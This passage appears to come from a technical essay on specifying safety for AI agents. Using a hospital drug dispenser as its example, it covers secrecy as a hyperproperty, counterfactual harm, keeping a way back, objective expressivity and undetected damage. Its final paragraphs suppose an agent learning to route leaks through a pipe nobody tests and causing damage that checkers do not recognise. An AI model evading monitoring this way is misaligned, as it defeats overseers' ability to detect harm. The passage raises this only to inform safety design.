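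The theorem does not cover deliberate misuse, prompts designed to deceive the predictor, or honest mistakes due to insufficient data or computing power. It also measures danger by the exact Bayesian probability given the data, which averages over theories. If the true theory has little weight, this average can be low for a very dangerous action, as with the 40% estimate in the dosing example. The 2024 bound would catch such an action if the true theory were still credible, but it assumes that the weights are calculated exactly.

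## What a verdict on single histories cannot express

Every guarantee so far rests on a verdict or score for one history at a time, but some reasonable safety requirements do not have this form. For example, whether a policy keeps a secret depends on how its histories compare with one another, and whether a dose did harm depends on what would have happened without it.

### Keeping a secret

Suppose the dispenser also gives a second medicine once a day, in the morning or the evening, and the two times are medically equivalent. It can read the patient's confidential diagnosis, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. Visitors can see when it gives the medicine, and the hospital requires that the time reveal nothing about the diagnosis. Consider three policies:

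- The coin policy picks the time by tossing a fair coin.
- The revealing policy picks the morning if the diagnosis is positive and the evening if it is negative.
- The reversed policy does the opposite.

Only the coin policy keeps the secret, but every history of the revealing policy, such as "positive, morning", can also occur under the coin policy. A verdict that accepts all of the coin policy's histories therefore also accepts all of the revealing policy's.

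Even if some risk is tolerated, a verdict on single histories cannot accept the coin policy and reject both the revealing and reversed policies. Choosing at random between those two policies before each run gives every history the same probability as the coin policy does. The coin policy's risk is therefore the average of their risks, whichever histories are labeled unsafe, so at least one of them is no riskier than the coin policy. For the same reason, no numerical score for histories can give the coin policy a higher expected score than both of the others.

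*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) develops a general theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of histories, and a system satisfies it if every history the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of sets of histories, and a system satisfies it if the set of all histories the system can produce is one of those sets. One example is non-interference, a computer security requirement. In its original form, deleting all commands from users with access to secrets must not change what other users observe. A history is therefore acceptable only if the system can also produce a matching history without those commands.

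Once histories have probabilities, an expected-cost constraint can express some hyperproperties, such as a limit on the average time to answer an alarm across all runs. This limit is a hyperproperty because a slow answer in one run is acceptable if the answers in other runs are fast enough. But such a constraint cannot express secrecy, as the three policies show.

Secrecy also creates a problem for shields. Removing some of a system's possible histories cannot violate an ordinary property that every history satisfies. A shield relies on this when it lets a learner choose freely among the permitted actions. But removing histories can violate a secrecy requirement. In Clarkson and Schneider's example, a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit satisfies the requirement that its possible outputs not depend on the secret, but a system that always outputs the secret bit does not. Likewise,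 a shield that permits both dose times also permits the revealing policy.

### The cost of comparing histories

A few finite histories can prove a breach of some hyperproperties. Suppose a system splits a secret into k parts, all of which are needed to reconstruct it. If each run reveals a different part, it takes k runs to reveal the secret. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement k-safety if every breach can be proved with at most k finite histories. They show that checking such a requirement is equivalent to checking an ordinary safety property on k copies of the system running side by side. The methods for known environments then apply, but a system with n states becomes one with up to nᵏ, so five copies of a 1,000-state system can have up to 10¹⁵ combined states.

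One version of secrecy can be checked with only two copies. It requires that any two runs that look the same to a visitor at the start continue to look the same. A dispenser that always gives the medicine in the morning meets this requirement, but the coin policy does not, because its dose times can differ between runs for no reason the visitor can see. This version is easier to check, but it is therefore stricter than the hospital needs.

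Ordinary temporal logic cannot express even this version, because each of its formulas describes a single history. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014) extends the logic with formulas that refer to several histories at once, such as "in any two runs, the doses match for as long as the alarms do". It also gives an algorithm for checking these formulas.

To allow the coin policy, the hospital can judge the distribution over histories and require that each dose time have the same probability under both diagnoses. If the dispenser chose the morning in 50% of runs with one diagnosis and 51% with the other, a standard test with a 5% false-alarm rate would need about 39,000 runs per diagnosis to have an 80% chance of detecting the violation. No number of runs can prove that the probabilities are exactly equal.

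If the hospital has access to the dispenser's software, it can add to the record instead. At each step, it computes the policy's action probabilities with the true diagnosis and again with the other one, and records both. This takes one extra calculation per step and allows a step verdict to detect any difference. However, it detects only direct use of the diagnosis. If patients with a positive diagnosis have more alarms, the doses given in response to those alarms still provide evidence about the diagnosis.

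### Harm compared with what would have happened

A history records what happened after a treatment, but not what would have happened without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm by comparing the two. In its example, half of patients with a disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. The survival rate is 80% for both, but only treatment 2 kills patients who would otherwise have lived. If the fatal reaction is independent of whether a patient would have survived untreated, such patients make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% of the total.

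Let U(y) be the utility of outcome y to the patient. If action a led to outcome y, its harm relative to a default action ā is

Σ over y\* of P(ā would have led to y\* | a led to y) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y)).

Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. The difference in expected utility between a and ā equals expected benefit minus expected harm, so an agent that maximizes expected utility is indifferent to extra harm if it comes with equal extra benefit.

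The probabilities in the formula come from a structural causal model, which specifies how each outcome results from the action and from hidden factors. Such a model contains information that no history can provide. Suppose an alarm sounds, the dispenser either gives a dose or waits, and the run ends with "quiet" or "collapse". Two causal models divide patients into hidden types as follows:

| Type of patient | Model 1 | Model 2 |
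|---|---|---|
| Collapses with or without a dose | 10% | 0% |
| Collapses only without a dose | 10% | 20% |
| Collapses only with a dose | 0% | 10% |
| Does not collapse in either case | 80% | 70% |

In both models, patients collapse after 10% of doses and 20% of waits. Suppose the dispenser gives a dose and the patient collapses. Under model 1, the patient would have collapsed anyway, so the dose was harmless, but under model 2, the dose caused the collapse.

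No verdict on the history can be right in both cases. Judging the policy's distribution over histories does not help either, because every policy has the same distribution under both models. The two models therefore describe the same environment, in the first section's sense. Even a randomized trial cannot distinguish them, since each patient either receives the dose or does not.

Richens and colleagues use pairs of models like these to prove a more general result about objectives that are the expected value of a score for the context, action and outcome. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. If the patient's utility depends enough on the outcome, then for any such objective there is a possible change in how actions lead to outcomes after which a policy can maximize the objective and still choose a strictly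 harmful action. Retraining after the change does not solve the problem.

The proof uses two actions with equal expected utility and two causal models with identical statistics. A different action is more harmful in each model. The objective ranks the actions the same way in both models, so it fails in at least one.

Penalizing risk is not a substitute for penalizing harm. In another of the paper's examples, an AI assistant manages an investment with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. It can scale the investment up or down, cancel it and return $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to the return whatever happens. An assistant that maximizes expected return minus a fixed multiple of the variance never makes this trade. If the multiple is large enough, it cancels the investment, which costs the owner money whenever the investment would have returned more than $80.

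### The cost of a causal model

With a causal model, a designer can subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. Richens and colleagues apply this to trial data on the drug aripiprazole. A dose lower than the one with the greatest average effect reduced expected harm by 90% and the average effect by 2%. But the calculation assumes that a patient's hidden factors would be the same at every dose, which the trial data cannot confirm. For runs of many steps, the method needs a causal model of every transition.

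If the causal model is unknown, the data still limit how much harm is possible. In the example above, the share of patients who collapse only with a dose cannot exceed the 10% who collapse after a dose or the 80% who do not collapse without one. The upper bound is therefore 10%, which is exact for model 2 and too high for model 1. Using the bound in place of the true harm is safe but can be very cautious. The bound is 20% for both treatments, although the true harm is zero for one and 10% for the other, so it gives no reason to prefer the harmless treatment.

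The result also depends on the default action. A dispenser that ignores every alarm causes no harm by definition if the default is to wait, but it may harm many patients if the default is standard care. Under a rival definition, harm depends on how the outcome compares with a default level of utility and whether the agent could have done better. Richens and colleagues object that this definition can classify harmless actions as harmful and is too hard to compute except in simple models.

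### Keeping a way back

Suppose the dispenser can travel between wards and must always be able to return to its charging station. In one hospital, a door that closes behind it reopens on request, while in another the door locks. If the dispenser never tries to return, its history is the same in both hospitals, but it has broken the requirement only in the second.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, call such tasks modal, because they concern what is possible as well as what happens. They define a modal reward, which can depend on the state, the action and the environment's transition probabilities. In any one known environment, some ordinary reward function ranks all policies the same way as the modal reward. But if the task really depends on what is possible, no single ordinary reward function does this in every environment.

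Unlike counterfactual harm, this requirement needs only information about the environment. A designer who knows the environment can work backward from the charging station, find every state from which the dispenser could return, and label the others unsafe. "Never enter an unsafe state" is then an ordinary safety property, and the methods for known environments apply. But the labels are valid only for that environment, so someone must recompute them whenever a door changes.

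A formal alternative is to record more in each state. Clarkson and Schneider note that a state can include the probabilities of all possible next states. If it includes them for every state and action, the history shows what the agent could have done, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

Skalse and Abate sketch a learning method for unknown environments but do not test it. While learning its main task, the agent also learns a separate value function for each ability it must keep, such as one that estimates how well it could return if it tried. It then earns little or no reward for entering a state from which it expects to be unable to return.

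The same method can discourage the agent from entering states from which it could quickly reach an unsafe state. With a discount factor of 0.7, for example, an unsafe state that the agent could enter in ten steps counts about 4% as much as one it could enter immediately. Skalse and Abate suggest that this margin could protect an agent whose simulator underestimates the danger.

The drawback is that the agent must learn about abilities it may never use. Its estimates converge only if it keeps exploring, and it may have to go through a door to find out whether the door locks behind it. Without restarts, a simulator or a mentor, the agent may trap itself by testing whether it can return.

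### Which objectives can express which preferences

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compare 17 ways of specifying an objective by the rankings of policies they can produce. One is at least as expressive as another if it can produce all of the other's rankings in every finite environment. The table lists five of them, each strictly more expressive than the one above it:

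| What the objective judges | A ranking that the row above cannot always produce |
|---|---|
| Each step, adding discounted rewards | – |
| Each whole history, averaging the scores | By the probability of satisfying a temporal-logic formula |
| The distribution over histories, with a numerical score | All policies that reach a probability threshold are equally good, and better than the rest |
| The distribution over histories, with a ranking but no score | By strict priorities, such as comparing reward only when safety is exactly equal |
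| The policy itself | One policy above another that differs only in states neither ever visits |

A verdict on histories belongs in the second row because it scores each history 1 or 0. The hospital's secrecy requirement belongs in the third row, where a suitable score is 1 if the dose times have the same probabilities under both diagnoses and 0 otherwise.

Subramani and colleagues point out that if there are finitely many possible histories, any ranking of distributions that needs more than an average score violates one of the axioms of expected utility theory. One could therefore object that preferences beyond the second row are irrational. One axiom, independence, implies that a random choice between two equally good options is just as good as either. The hospital violates this when it rejects both the revealing and the reversed policy but accepts a coin toss between them. Its preference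 still seems reasonable, because visitors who don't see the result of the toss learn nothing from the dose time.

The last row matters if conditions change. Two policies can have the same distribution over histories in today's ward even though one would give a fatal dose in a situation that never arises there. Judging both policies across a class of environments can reveal the difference if the situation arises in at least one of those environments.

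The comparison has two limits that matter for safety. It lets the designer choose a different objective for each environment, so it does not solve the problem of the locked door. It also covers only memoryless policies, for which the occupancy measure determines the whole distribution over histories. The two dispensers in the first section's quiet ward showed that the occupancy measure does not determine this distribution when policies have memory.

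Greater expressive power may also make an objective impractical. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no efficient method can optimize the most expressive kinds in general, but they do not study this question. One of their constructions matches the third row by combining ordinary reward functions, one for every possible transition. It would need more than 250,000 reward functions even for the 225-cell grid discussed earlier.

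### Damage outside the record

The agent's record can also omit damage that occurred. Suppose each dose has a 1% chance of leaking some of the drug into the hospital's water supply, where no sensor detects it. A verdict on the full history of the world would label every run with a leak unsafe. But a run with a leak can produce the same dispenser record as a run without one, so a verdict on that record must accept both runs or reject both.

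A numerical score can express more than a yes-or-no label. Let g(h) be the probability that damage has occurred, given the record h. The policy chooses actions using only the record, so its probabilities cancel out when the designer calculates g(h), which is therefore the same for every policy. The total risk of hidden damage is

Σ over h of P(h) × g(h),

which is an expected score for records. If leaks are independent, a record with ten doses has a score of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. A designer who knows the leak rate can therefore limit the risk of hidden damage with the same methods as any other expected cost.

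The dispenser can't learn the leak rate, however much experience it has, because an environment where 1% of doses leak produces the same records with the same probabilities as one where none do. A cautious prior can lead the agent to give fewer doses, but no one can tell from the record whether the caution was necessary.

The hospital therefore has to add to the record, for example by testing the water. If it tests only a sample of runs, it again needs thousands of runs without a leak to support a limit as low as 0.1%. A water test also detects only the substances it was designed to find, and a capable agent might cause damage that the people checking the results do not recognize.

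The hospital must also decide whether the dispenser should receive the test results. Without the results, computing a safe policy becomes a problem with a partly hidden state, which can take exponential time or be undecidable. Receiving them lets the dispenser learn from its mistakes, but if it loses reward only for detected leaks, it may also learn to use a pipe that nobody tests.
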